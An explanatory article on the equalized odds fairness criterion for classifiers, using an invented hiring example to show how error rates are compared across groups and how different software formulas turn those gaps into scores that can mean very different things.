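# Equalized odds: what the fairness criterion requires, how it is scored, and what a score of 90 percent means

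## What does equalized odds require of a classifier?

Equalized odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, which are rules or statistical models that put each case into a class such as "accept" or "reject". A classifier satisfies the criterion when it makes each kind of error at the same rate in every group being compared, such as women and men. For example, a hiring tool must accept qualified women at the same rate as qualified men, and unqualified women at the same rate as unqualified men.

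Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named and formally defined equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It is now a routine check, and *Common fairness metrics*, in the user guide to the open-source fairness-testing library Fairlearn, presents it as one of three metrics in common use. Strictly, equalized odds is a yes-or-no condition, but measured error rates almost never match exactly, so analysts summarize the gaps between groups as a score, such as 90 percent. Readers need to know which rates went into the score to interpret it.

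### Counting the errors

Checking equalized odds requires three facts about each person: their group, the classifier's prediction and the label. A group is a set of people who share a protected attribute such as sex or race. The label is the recorded outcome that the analyst treats as the truth. It might be whether a borrower repaid a loan, or how an employee's performance was rated after a year in the job.

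In an invented example, a company uses a classifier to screen 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. We assume that every applicant is correctly labeled as qualified or unqualified. A positive label means qualified, and a positive prediction means accepted. Each group has its own confusion matrix, a table that counts the applicants with each of the four combinations of label and prediction.

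| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified, accepted (true positives) | 400 | 140 |
| Qualified, rejected (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Not qualified | 500 | 800 |
| Not qualified, accepted (false positives) | 50 | 160 |
| Not qualified, rejected (true negatives) | 450 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| True-positive rate (TPR) | 80% | 70% |
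| False-positive rate (FPR) | 10% | 20% |
| Share accepted | 45% | 30% |

The base rate is the share of a group's applicants whose label is positive, and it does not depend on the classifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier predicts as positive, which is 400 of 500 in group A and 140 of 200 in group B. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the classifier predicts as positive, which is 50 of 500 in group A and 160 of 800 in group B.

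The FPR is easy to confuse with the share of accepted applicants who are unqualified. The company accepts 300 people from group B, and 160 of them, more than half, are unqualified. But the FPR is 20 percent, because it is 160 divided by all 800 unqualified applicants in the group, not by the 300 accepted ones.

### The definition

Under the 2016 definition, a classifier satisfies equalized odds if its prediction is independent of the protected attribute, conditional on the label. In the hiring case, someone who knows whether an applicant is qualified cannot guess the classifier's decision any better by learning the applicant's group. Acceptance rates may still differ between groups, but only because the groups' qualification rates differ.

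In symbols, let Ŷ be the prediction and Y the label, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let G be the group. (Hardt and colleagues write A for the protected attribute, a letter that already names a group here.) With ⊥ for independence, the definition is

Ŷ ⊥ G | Y

This means that for each value of the label, every possible prediction must have the same probability in all groups. When there are only two predictions, one equation per label is enough, since the probability of rejection is one minus the probability of acceptance. Two labels then leave two equations:

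Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

The upper equation requires equal TPRs across groups, and the lower one requires equal FPRs. The hiring classifier fails both, since its TPRs are 80 and 70 percent and its FPRs are 10 and 20 percent. It is worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in group B. Because the false-negative rate is one minus the TPR, the two equations together are equivalent to equal false-negative and false-positive rates, which the textbook chapter *Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) calls error rate parity. The general definition also covers labels and decisions with more than two values. For example, a label with three grades and a decision with three options would give six equations for each pair of groups.

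The test uses only the eight inner counts of the table. Hardt and colleagues call such criteria "oblivious", meaning that they depend only on how prediction, label and group occur together. The analyst doesn't need to see the applicants' other features or how the model works, so an outsider can test a proprietary system if someone supplies the outcomes.

Equalized odds requires equal accuracy across groups among qualified applicants and among unqualified applicants, but overall accuracy can still differ when base rates differ. Hardt and colleagues write that equalized odds enforces equally high accuracy in all groups, and Fairlearn repeats the phrase, but this is true only within each of those two categories. If the company improved its classifier until group B had the same TPR of 80 percent and FPR of 10 percent as group A, equalized odds would hold exactly. The classifier would then decide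 correctly on 160 of the 200 qualified and 720 of the 800 unqualified applicants in group B, which is 88 percent of the group, compared with 85 percent of group A.

### Risk scores and ROC curves

Many classifiers compute a score, say from 0 to 100, and accept everyone above a threshold. The threshold affects both TPR and FPR. If the company sets it so high that nobody passes, both rates are zero. As the company lowers it, more people pass, both qualified and unqualified, until everyone passes and both rates reach 100 percent.

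A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots that path, with FPR on the horizontal axis, TPR on the vertical axis and one point for each threshold. A score that separates the qualified from the unqualified well produces a curve that bulges towards the top left corner, while a score no better than chance produces the diagonal, where the two rates are equal. The hiring classifier has a single threshold, so each group has one point. Group A's point is at an FPR of 10 percent and a TPR of 80 percent, and group B's is at an FPR of 20 percent and a TPR of 70 percent.

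Hardt and colleagues also apply equalized odds to scores, requiring a score to be independent of group given the true label. With a binary label, this holds exactly when the groups' ROC curves coincide at every threshold, meaning that the groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate at each one. Applying any one threshold to all groups then gives a classifier that satisfies equalized odds.

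To satisfy the criterion, the two groups' ROC curves must agree at every threshold, not just have the same shape. Suppose a score works equally well in both groups, except that the software adds ten points for every member of group A. The curves have the same shape, but the point that group B reaches at a threshold of 60 is the point that group A reaches at 70. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" and reserve "identical" for curves that agree threshold by threshold. With a common threshold of 60, group A would have a higher acceptance rate among both its qualified and its unqualified members. The area under the ROC curve, a popular summary of how well a score predicts, would be the same for both groups and so would not reveal the problem.

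Hardt and colleagues applied the test to American credit scores, using data based on a sample of 301,536 scores from 2003. The label was whether a person defaulted, meaning that they left a debt on any account unpaid for 90 days or more during the following 18 to 24 months. At a threshold of 620, which lenders commonly used for prime-rate loans, black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not default. The ROC curves also differed in shape, and the curve for the white majority was the highest. A lower curve means that the score predicts default less well for that group, and it is not evidence that the group defaults more.

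### Equal opportunity and demographic parity

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in the same paper, requires only that the TPR be equal across groups. In hiring, qualified applicants must have the same chance of being selected in every group, but the rule does not limit how the classifier treats unqualified applicants. Demographic parity ignores the true label and requires only that the same share of each group be predicted positive. Google's machine-learning glossary gives the example of an imaginary university, which achieves parity if it admits the same percentage of Lilliputians as of Brobdingnagians, even if one group is better qualified on average.

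The hiring classifier fails all three criteria, since it accepts 45 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. Changing only its decisions in group B shows how a classifier can meet one criterion and fail another.

| Decisions in group B | Qualified accepted (of 200) | Unqualified accepted (of 800) | TPR | FPR | Share accepted | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they stand | 140 | 160 | 70% | 20% | 30% | None |
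| Same error rates as group A | 160 | 80 | 80% | 10% | 24% | Equalized odds and equal opportunity |
| More lenient screening | 160 | 240 | 80% | 30% | 40% | Equal opportunity only |
| Lottery for 450 places | 90 | 360 | 45% | 45% | 45% | Demographic parity only |

(The lottery row gives the average result of a random draw.)

In the second row, complying with equalized odds cuts acceptances in group B, which already had fewer, from 300 to 240 and widens the difference in acceptance from 15 to 21 points. This happens because group B loses 80 false positives, half of its current number, and gains only 20 true positives. The table also shows that a classifier can satisfy either equalized odds or demographic parity and fail the other, so Fairlearn's description of equalized odds as "stricter than demographic parity" is imprecise. Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity, which is one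 of its two requirements.

A short piece of algebra settles when equalized odds and demographic parity can hold together. In any group,

share accepted = base rate × TPR + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, start from this identity. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's leaves

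difference in share accepted = difference in base rates × (TPR − FPR)

For the second row of the table, the difference is 30 points times 0.7, or the 21 points already found. The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, as a lottery would. So when base rates differ, no classifier with any predictive value satisfies both criteria.

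Bargh and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications from 6,000 experienced workers, a third of whom repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, a tenth of whom do. If the bank selects 30 percent of the repayers and 30 percent of the non-repayers in each group, it meets both criteria but does not distinguish repayers from non-repayers. If it raises the TPR to 70 percent in both groups and keeps the FPR at 30 percent, it selects 43 percent of the experienced workers and 34 percent of the young ones. To select 30 percent of each group at that TPR, it would need an FPR of 10 percent for experienced workers and about 26 percent for young ones.

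### Why Hardt and colleagues rejected demographic parity

The 2016 paper makes two objections to demographic parity, both credited to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. The first is that the criterion does not ensure fairness. A company can choose carefully in group A, pick at random in group B and still pass, as the last row of the table shows. Barocas and colleagues add that people hired carelessly from group B will on average do worse in the job, and their results will then look like evidence against the group. This can happen without any ill will, because a company that has mostly hired from group A has more data on that group, and its classifier may make fewer errors there.

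The other objection is that demographic parity can rule out a perfect classifier. In the running example, a classifier that made no mistakes would accept 500 people (50 percent) from group A and 200 (20 percent) from group B. To reach parity, the company would have to turn away qualified people from group A, accept unqualified people from group B, or both. Hardt and colleagues think that a predictor that always matches the actual outcome can hardly count as discriminatory, and they treat its exclusion as a defect in demographic parity.

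A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. If Ŷ always equals Y, the TPR is 100 percent and the FPR is zero in every group, whatever the base rates. Near-perfect classifiers come close to satisfying it. For example, if the TPR is at least 95 percent in every group, no two groups' TPRs can differ by more than five points. "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning," which introduced the criterion, presents this compatibility with accuracy as an advantage, since a company that must equalize its error rates has a reason to collect better data on the people it currently misjudges.

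An imperfect classifier can also pass. One that accepts everybody has a TPR and an FPR of 100 percent in each group, and one that rejects everybody has zero for both. Because of these trivial solutions, which Hardt and colleagues acknowledge, passing doesn't show that a classifier is good at its task. A perfect classifier is one that always matches the label, so if the label is a prejudiced manager's rating, a classifier that reproduces the rating exactly also passes.

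The main argument for demographic parity over equalized odds is that it needs no labels. Bargh and colleagues point out that trustworthy labels are often scarce, and they cite the anti-discrimination assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which relies on a comparison equivalent to demographic parity. Fairlearn suggests demographic parity where the input data are known to contain biases. The argument from the perfect classifier is convincing only where the label can be trusted, so it is much stronger when the label records loan repayment than when it records a supervisor's opinion.

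### Other names, and what "positive" means

Equalized odds has several names in the literature. Barocas and colleagues call it separation, because the label separates the prediction from the group. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, also treat equalized odds as the form that separation takes for binary classifiers. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), working independently of Hardt and colleagues, coined "disparate mistreatment" for unequal misclassification rates in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*. Barocas and colleagues list avoiding disparate mistreatment as equivalent to equalized odds. Other names are "error rate balance" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality", while "predictive equality" refers to the FPR half alone. The idea is older than all of these names, and Barocas and colleagues trace equal true-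 and false-positive rates to the literature on fair testing, where Mary Lewis reviewed them as a criterion in 1978.

The word "odds" is misleading here, because checking equalized odds means comparing plain rates, such as 80 percent with 70 percent. In betting and statistics, odds are the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1.

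The word "positive" causes more serious confusion. In the hiring example a positive prediction is a benefit, so a false negative denies a qualified person a job and a false positive gives one to an unqualified person. In criminal justice the positive class is usually the bad outcome. COMPAS, a tool for estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend, flags people as high risk, so a false positive is a person wrongly flagged. Bargh and colleagues recount the finding that made the tool notorious: African American defendants had the higher FPR, and Caucasian defendants had the higher false-negative rate. Both differences favoured the Caucasian defendants, but a reader who carried over the meanings from hiring would mistake the higher FPR for leniency toward African American defendants.

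Equalized odds requires the same thing whichever outcome is coded as positive. If the company recorded "unqualified" and "reject" as positive, the TPR gap and the FPR gap would swap, and both would still have to be zero. Equal opportunity, however, depends on the coding. Hardt and colleagues define it for the case where the positive label is the advantaged one, such as not defaulting on a loan. A lender who codes default as positive and applies the formula unchanged will equalize the share of defaulters it correctly refuses across groups, but will not check the share of reliable borrowers who get a loan.

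## How are unequal error rates turned into one score?

With two groups, equalized odds involves four rates, which a score condenses into one number. An analyst can subtract the rates or divide them, report the worse of the TPR and FPR comparisons or their mean, and keep or drop the direction of each gap. With three or more groups, the analyst also has to choose which groups to compare. Software packages differ in these choices, so the hiring classifier from the previous section can score 50, 90 or 100 percent on the same 2,000 applicants.

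In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) call a formula of this kind a "meta-metric", meaning a measure computed from other measures. They found that fairness researchers used meta-metrics widely but had given them little attention.

### Subtracting or dividing

In the hiring example, the TPRs are 80 percent in group A and 70 percent in group B, and the FPRs are 10 and 20 percent. Subtracting gives a gap of 10 points for each rate. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 87.5 percent for the TPRs (70/80) but 50 percent for the FPRs (10/20). Only the ratio shows that an unqualified applicant from group B is twice as likely to be accepted as one from group A.

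Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, derived the exact relation between the two methods. They express both as violations, where zero means equality. The difference violation is the gap itself, and the ratio violation is one minus the ratio. For any pair of rates,

ratio violation = difference violation ÷ higher rate

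In the example, the ratio violation is 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 0.125 for the TPRs and 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 0.50 for the FPRs. No rate can exceed 1, so the ratio violation is never smaller than the difference violation, and it can be far larger when both rates are low. Yeh and colleagues give the case of a tool that wrongly labels 2 percent of Black defendants and 1 percent of white defendants as high-risk, which makes the difference violation 1 percentage point and the ratio violation 50 percent.

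Researchers tested how far the methods can diverge on real data by drawing 1.5 million random sets of parameters for a logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. They used the COMPAS data and LIAR, a collection of statements by American political speakers. The groups' accuracies stayed between 30 and 70 percent, and in that range the difference and the ratio rose almost together. False-positive and false-negative rates ran from 0 to 100 percent, and the same difference could correspond to a wide range of ratios. Removing race or party, and close proxies for them, from the inputs was enough to make the differences small, but the ratios still ranged from 0 to 1. Because nobody would deploy a classifier with random parameters, these results show what is possible rather than what is typical.

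When classifiers were trained with a simple penalty for unfairness, it hardly mattered whether the penalty used the difference or the ratio. When they were trained with an algorithm that guarantees a fairness limit with high confidence, limiting the difference in FNRs left the ratios widely scattered on the COMPAS data, while limiting the ratio controlled both. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless the application gives a reason not to use it, and say that reporting both is better still. Habit seems to explain much current practice. The team asked five research groups that had used one of the methods in recent conference papers, and all five had chosen the difference because earlier work had.

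A weakness of the ratio is that it depends on how the analyst describes the errors. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of unqualified applicants whom the classifier correctly rejects, or one minus the FPR. It is 90 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. Subtracting both rates from one leaves the gap at 10 points but changes the ratio from 50 percent to 80/90, or 89 percent. A ratio score built from the TPR and the TNR would therefore be 87.5 percent, the smaller of 87.5 and 89, even though the classifier's decisions are the same.

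The same problem arises in health research. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* warns that relative inequality changes depending on whether analysts compare the presence or the absence of an illness, and advises them to keep to one definition. Fairness researchers differ in which rates they compare. Yeh and colleagues test equal opportunity with FNRs, which gives the hiring classifier a ratio of 67 percent (20/30), whereas dividing its TPRs gives 87.5 percent. The ratio score also depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If the company recorded "unqualified" and "reject" as positive, the standard ratio score would rise from 50 to 67 percent, while the difference score would stay at 90. A ratio score is therefore hard to interpret unless its publisher names the rates.

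### Taking the worse comparison or the mean

Once the analyst has compared the TPRs and the FPRs, two results remain. Fairlearn offers two ways to combine them in its equalized odds difference. The default, "worst case", is

max(highest TPR − lowest TPR, highest FPR − lowest FPR)

and the option "mean" is

½ × [(highest TPR − lowest TPR) + (highest FPR − lowest FPR)]

Both are zero when equalized odds holds exactly. The equalized odds ratio in Fairlearn follows the same pattern, with one as the best value. Its worst case is

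min(lowest TPR ÷ highest TPR, lowest FPR ÷ highest FPR)

and its mean option averages the two ratios.

Both of the hiring classifier's gaps are 10 points, so the worst gap and the mean gap are the same. They differ when one gap is larger than the other. If the company adopted the more lenient screening for group B described earlier, the TPRs would match at 80 percent and the FPRs would be 10 and 30 percent, making the worst gap 20 points and the mean gap 10. The mean gap can be as little as half the worst one. The choice of score also depends on the software version, because Fairlearn 0.9 offered only the worst case.

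The R package yardstick, which provides performance measures, implements the worst-case difference in *R/fair-equalized_odds.R*. The function finds the range of sensitivity (the TPR) and the range of specificity (the TNR) across groups and returns the larger, so its result matches Fairlearn's default. Users can also supply their own way of combining the rates, but this takes care. A simplified example in the documentation pools sensitivities and specificities before taking the range. On the hiring data, it would subtract group B's sensitivity of 70 percent from group A's specificity of 90 percent and return 20 points. It would return a violation even if both groups had identical rates, unless sensitivity equaled specificity.

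### Keeping or dropping the signs

IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360, or AIF360, includes a measure called the average odds difference, which keeps the direction of each gap. It compares an "unprivileged" group with a "privileged" one. With group B as the unprivileged group, the formula is

½ × [(FPR of B − FPR of A) + (TPR of B − TPR of A)]

For the hiring classifier, this is half of (20 − 10) + (70 − 80), which is zero because the positive and negative gaps cancel. The odds are still unequal, even though zero indicates equality of odds according to the documentation.

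The signed average is equivalent to taking half the sum of TPR and FPR in each group and subtracting one result from the other. Each result is the share of a group that the classifier would accept if exactly half the group were qualified, and for the hiring classifier it is 45 percent in both groups. The signed average therefore compares how lenient the classifier is towards each group, not how accurate it is. It would miss even the lottery from the previous section, in which the company picks 45 percent of group B at random. Group B's TPR would then be 35 points lower than group A's and its FPR 35 points higher, so the signed average would still be zero. The two differences offset each other when a classifier has both a lower TPR and a higher FPR for one group, which is the kind of disparity that equalized odds is supposed to expose.

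The toolkit also has a version without signs. The average odds error in AIF360 is

½ × [|FPR of B − FPR of A| + |TPR of B − TPR of A|]

which is 10 points for the hiring classifier. The older interface of AIF360 calls the same quantity the average absolute odds difference, so one word in the name separates a perfect result from a violation of 10 points.

Fairlearn has a mean option because its developers noticed the cancellation. A contributor had proposed adding "average odds" as a new function, mainly because people knew it from AIF360. In the discussion of that change, *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio*, Fairlearn developer Miro Dudík pointed out that AIF360 lets the signs "cancel out", while the proposed code took absolute values first. Another participant was very surprised, since people look at FPR and TPR separately to see what overall accuracy hides. Dudík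 suggested adding an option to the existing functions, partly so that two different quantities would not have similar names. One participant had a reservation about any average, because a very low FPR could offset a very high FNR, and generally advised computing the two rates separately.

The Alan Turing Institute's reference page *Average Odds Difference* also lists this masking effect as a limitation. You can't tell from the metric's name alone which formula someone used. IBM's product documentation page *Average odds difference metric* describes a difference in false-positive and false-negative rates, but then introduces formulas for the false-positive and true-positive rates. It also gives a range of 0 to 1 but explains what values below 0 mean. True-positive and false-negative gaps have opposite signs, so a signed average of the hiring classifier's FPR and FNR gaps would be 10 points,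 not zero.

Dropping the signs has a drawback too. Unsigned scores don't show which group the classifier treats worse, because every one of them would stay the same if groups A and B traded places. Reporting the two signed gaps separately avoids both problems.

### Comparing more than two groups

Suppose three equally large groups of qualified applicants have TPRs of 75, 80 and 85 percent. The highest and lowest are 10 percentage points apart, but if the analyst uses the middle group as the reference, the largest gap is 5 points. AIF360's average odds formulas compare only two groups. If the analyst pools the 75 and 85 percent groups as "unprivileged", their combined TPR is 80 percent, the same as the middle group's, so the formulas show no TPR gap.

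By default, Fairlearn compares the highest group rate with the lowest. Its other setting, "to overall", compares each group's rate with the overall rate and keeps the largest deviation. The overall rate always lies between the highest and lowest group rates, so this setting never gives a larger difference than the default. In the hiring example, the overall TPR is 77.1 percent (540 of 700) and the overall FPR is 16.2 percent (210 of 1,300). The largest deviation is 7.1 points, the amount by which group B's TPR falls below the overall TPR. Group A's TPR is only 2.9 points above the overall TPR, because group A supplies 500 of the 700 qualified applicants and so has more weight in it.

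A ratio to a fixed reference group shows which group has the higher rate. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) computes such ratios for selection rates, for example dividing the rate of the lowest income quartile by that of the highest in a lending dataset. The ratio can exceed 1, and a departure from 1 in either direction counts as a disparity. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which examines a classifier used in child welfare, instead compares every pair of groups. For each pair, it divides the smaller FNR by the larger and the smaller FPR by the larger, then reports the minimum of the 12 ratios, which is 0.60 in its worked example. This minimum always comes from the highest and lowest rates, so it is the worst-case ratio again, but with FNRs in place of TPRs.

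All these methods keep only one comparison. Lum and colleagues list several alternatives that use every group. These include the mean absolute deviation, which averages each group's distance from the mean, and the generalized entropy index, an inequality measure from economics that AIF360 and LinkedIn's LiFT toolkit use. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, makes the same distinction between measures of the worst pair and measures of overall dispersion.

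If nine groups have a TPR of 80 percent and a tenth has 60 percent, the gap between the highest and lowest TPR is 20 points. The gap would still be 20 points if four more groups fell to 60 percent, whereas the mean absolute deviation would rise from 3.6 to 10 points. But the mean absolute deviation can also fall without any improvement for the group with the lowest TPR. With only two groups, at 80 and 60 percent, it is 10 points, and adding eight more groups at 80 percent lowers it to 3.6.

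Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, observed this dilution in simulated data. When they added groups while holding the largest imbalance fixed, the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates stayed level, but their preferred measure, the PQ Index, fell. They consider the index's sensitivity to all groups an advantage. It was also steadier when they split the Adult dataset of American census records into as many as 50 groups by gender, race and age. Some of those groups had no members in one of the classes, which can make the highest-to-lowest gap extreme.

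However, their version of equalized odds has a separate flaw. It averages TPR and FPR within each group, then measures inequality between the averages, so opposite differences in the two rates can cancel out. The hiring classifier's average is 45 percent in both groups, so the index would be zero, just as AIF360's signed average is.

### Reporting a violation or a score

In most software, the best value is 0 for a difference in error rates and 1 for a ratio. Subtracting the difference from 100 percent makes higher values better for both. Here, "difference score" means 100 percent minus the larger of the TPR and FPR differences, and "ratio score" means the smaller of the TPR and FPR ratios.

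The table applies each rule to the hiring classifier, and then to the two variants in which only the decisions in group B change.

| Rule | Software | Current decisions | More lenient screening of B | Lottery in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference score (worse gap) | Fairlearn default, yardstick | 90% | 80% | 65% |
| Mean absolute gap | Fairlearn "mean", AIF360 average odds error | 90% | 90% | 65% |
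| Signed average gap | AIF360 average odds difference | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Worse gap from overall rate | Fairlearn "to overall" | 92.9% | 87.7% | 75% |
| Ratio score (worse ratio) | Fairlearn default | 50% | 33.3% | 22.2% |
| Mean of the two ratios | Fairlearn "mean" | 68.8% | 66.7% | 39.2% |
| Worse ratio, with TNR replacing FPR | None of these by default | 87.5% | 77.8% | 56.3% |

(For the gaps, the score is 100 percent minus the size of the violation.)

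The rules produce different rankings as well as different scores. Lenient screening lowers the difference score by 10 points but leaves the mean absolute gap unchanged, and the lottery ranks above lenient screening on the signed average. An analyst comparing two classifiers could therefore reverse their ranking by changing the rule.

Published results show similar gaps between scores. *Toward Mitigating Sex Bias in Pilot Trainees' Stress and Fatigue Modeling* (2024) reports an equalized odds ratio of 49.1 percent and an equalized odds difference of 17.7 percent for the same classifier before correction, which give scores of 49.1 and 82.3 percent. After correction, the difference fell to 8.1 percent, which raised the difference-based score to 91.9 percent.

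A very bad score can also come from very few people. The three-group example in Fairlearn's user guide has an equalized odds difference of 1.0 and a ratio of 0.0, the worst possible values. The TPRs are 40, 50 and 60 percent, but the extreme result comes from the FPRs, which are 0 percent in one group and 100 percent in another. Those two groups contain only three actual negatives between them.

### More than two classes

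Many decisions have more than two outcomes. If the hiring company sorted people into "reject", "interview" and "hire", and had a correct label of the same three kinds for each applicant, every group's confusion matrix would have nine cells. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, measure the violation as the largest gap in any cell between any two groups:

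max over j, k, a, b of |Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = a) − Pr(Ŷ = k | Y = j, G = b)|

Here j is the true class, k is the predicted class, and a and b are two groups. With two classes, the formula reduces to Fairlearn's worst-case difference. To cover several protected attributes at once, the team treats each combination, such as foreign women, as a separate group.

Analysts often test one class against all the others combined, a shortcut called one-vs-rest, instead of using the full matrix. To measure what this shortcut misses, Grazioso and colleagues divided the people in the Adult dataset into three classes by income and education, trained a random forest classifier, and compared women with men, averaging the results over ten splits of the data.

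| Test of the same three-class classifier | Largest gap | Difference score |
|---|---|---|
| All nine cells | 33.4 points | 66.6% |
| Low income and low education vs rest | 9.1 points | 90.9% |
| Low income and high education vs rest | 33.4 points | 66.6% |
| High income vs rest | 17.8 points | 82.2% |

Only one of the three one-vs-rest tests showed the whole gap, and an analyst would not know beforehand which one to run. Even running all three is not always enough. The team also classified university students as dropouts, still enrolled or graduates, and formed groups from gender and international status. The full matrix gave a gap of 61.4 points, but the largest one-vs-rest gap was 44.6. Comparing graduates with the rest preserves the share of actual graduates classified as graduates. But it combines dropouts misclassified as graduates with enrolled students misclassified as graduates,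 so a small gap in one error can mask a large gap in the other.

The name "equalized odds" is ambiguous in this setting too. Grazioso and colleagues note that earlier researchers applied it to a weaker test that compares only the diagonal of the matrix, which holds the share of each true class that the classifier gets right. With two classes, the diagonal contains the TPR and the TNR, so the diagonal test misses nothing. With three, suppose the company correctly classifies 80 percent of the people who deserve "hire" in both groups, but gives the other 20 percent an interview in group A and rejects them in group B. The diagonal test gives that part of the matrix a perfect score, while the full test finds a gap of 20 points.

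They call the weaker test Diagonal Equality and propose a counterpart, Off-diagonal Equality, which compares only the mistakes. If each kind of mistake is equally common in all groups, correct decisions must be too, because the shares for each true class add up to one. When the rates are not exactly equal, the two tests can give different results. In a three-class problem, a 20-point gap in correct decisions can be split into two 10-point gaps in mistakes, so the off-diagonal test would show a gap of only 10 points.

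With three classes and four groups, the full formula makes 54 comparisons (nine cells for each of six pairs of groups) and returns only the largest gap. Grazioso and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the maximum is a limitation and plan to try other ways of combining the gaps. The maximum also gives all mistakes equal weight. In the hiring case, the largest gap might be in how often people who deserved an offer got an interview instead, while a slightly smaller gap in outright rejections would go unreported.

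## What does a score of 90 percent mean?

Readers can interpret a score of 90 percent only if its publisher names the formula. If it is a difference score, the largest gap between any two groups, in either TPR or FPR, is 10 percentage points. If it is a ratio score, the lowest TPR is at least 90 percent of the highest, the same is true of FPR, and at least one of the two ratios is exactly 90 percent. The hiring classifier has a difference score of 90 percent but a ratio score of 50 percent.

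Both formulas compare rates for whole groups, so a score of 90 percent does not mean that the classifier treats 90 percent of people fairly. It also does not mean that the classifier is 90 percent accurate. The hiring classifier classifies 1,630 of its 2,000 applicants correctly, or 81.5 percent, and a classifier that is wrong half the time can still score 100 percent.

A difference score of zero requires a TPR or an FPR of 100 percent in one group and 0 percent in another. Yeh and colleagues point out that a model can reach this extreme if it sees the protected attribute and decides on that alone. Without the attribute and its close proxies, the extreme is harder to reach, so the gaps may be small before anyone has tried to make the classifier fair. A score of 90 percent therefore also doesn't mean that the classifier is nine tenths of the way to fairness.

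Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) scored 126 face recognition algorithms in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*, using error rates from tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each score was 100 percent minus the average of the largest gaps between groups in two error rates: the false match rate (how often the algorithm pairs photos of two different people) and the false non-match rate (how often it fails to pair two photos of the same person). More than 95 percent of the scores were between 90 and 100 percent, so an algorithm that scored 90 percent would rank near the bottom. Despite these high scores, the highest false match rate in any group was typically 40 to 50 times the lowest.

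The other formulas from the previous section give 90 percent yet more meanings.

| Rule behind the score | What 90 percent means | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Difference score | The larger gap is 10 points | FPRs of 0% and 10% |
| Mean absolute gap | The two gaps add up to 20 points | A TPR gap of 20 points, if the FPRs are equal |
| Signed average gap | The two signed gaps add up to 20 points in either direction | An FPR 60 points higher and a TPR 40 points lower in one group |
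| Worse gap from overall rate | The largest deviation from the overall rate is 10 points | Two groups 20 points apart |
| Ratio score | The smaller ratio is 90% | TPRs of 100% and 90% |
| Mean of the two ratios | The two ratios add up to 180% | One FPR 20% below the other, if the TPRs are equal |
| Worse ratio, with TNR replacing FPR | The smaller of the TPR and TNR ratios is 90% | FPRs of 0% and 10% |

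### A difference score of 90 percent

All five classifiers below have a difference score of 90 percent.

| Classifier | TPR in A and B | FPR in A and B | Ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring classifier | 80%, 70% | 10%, 20% | 50% |
| Few false positives in A | 80%, 80% | 1%, 11% | 9.1% |
| Few misses in A | 99%, 89% | 10%, 10% | 89.9% |
| Many misses in both groups | 50%, 60% | 10%, 10% | 83.3% |
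| Nobody accepted from B | 10%, 0% | 1%, 0% | 0% |

If the false positive rate is 1 percent in group A and 11 percent in group B, an actual negative in group B is eleven times as likely to get a positive prediction as one in group A. In hiring, this means that a larger share of group B's unqualified applicants get jobs, while in fraud detection it means that a larger share of its honest people are falsely accused.

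With a TPR of 99 percent for group A and 89 percent for group B, the classifier misses 1 percent of the qualified people in group A and 11 percent in group B. A qualified applicant from group B is eleven times as likely to be turned away as one from group A. The ratio score is still 89.9 percent because it is calculated from the TPRs rather than the miss rates.

TPRs of 50 and 60 percent also differ by 10 points, but the classifier misses 50 percent of the qualified people in group A and 40 percent in group B. Qualified people in group A are only 1.25 times as likely to be missed as those in group B. The high miss rates in both groups are a bigger problem than the gap between them.

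In the last row, the company accepts a tenth of the qualified people in group A and nobody from group B. If no group's TPR or FPR is above 10 percent, no gap can exceed 10 points, so the difference score cannot fall below 90 percent. A very selective company therefore scores well no matter whom it chooses. If the company had only 20 jobs for its 2,000 applicants and gave every job to a qualified person from group A, the TPRs would be 4 percent (20 of 500) for group A and zero for group B, and the difference score would be 96 percent.

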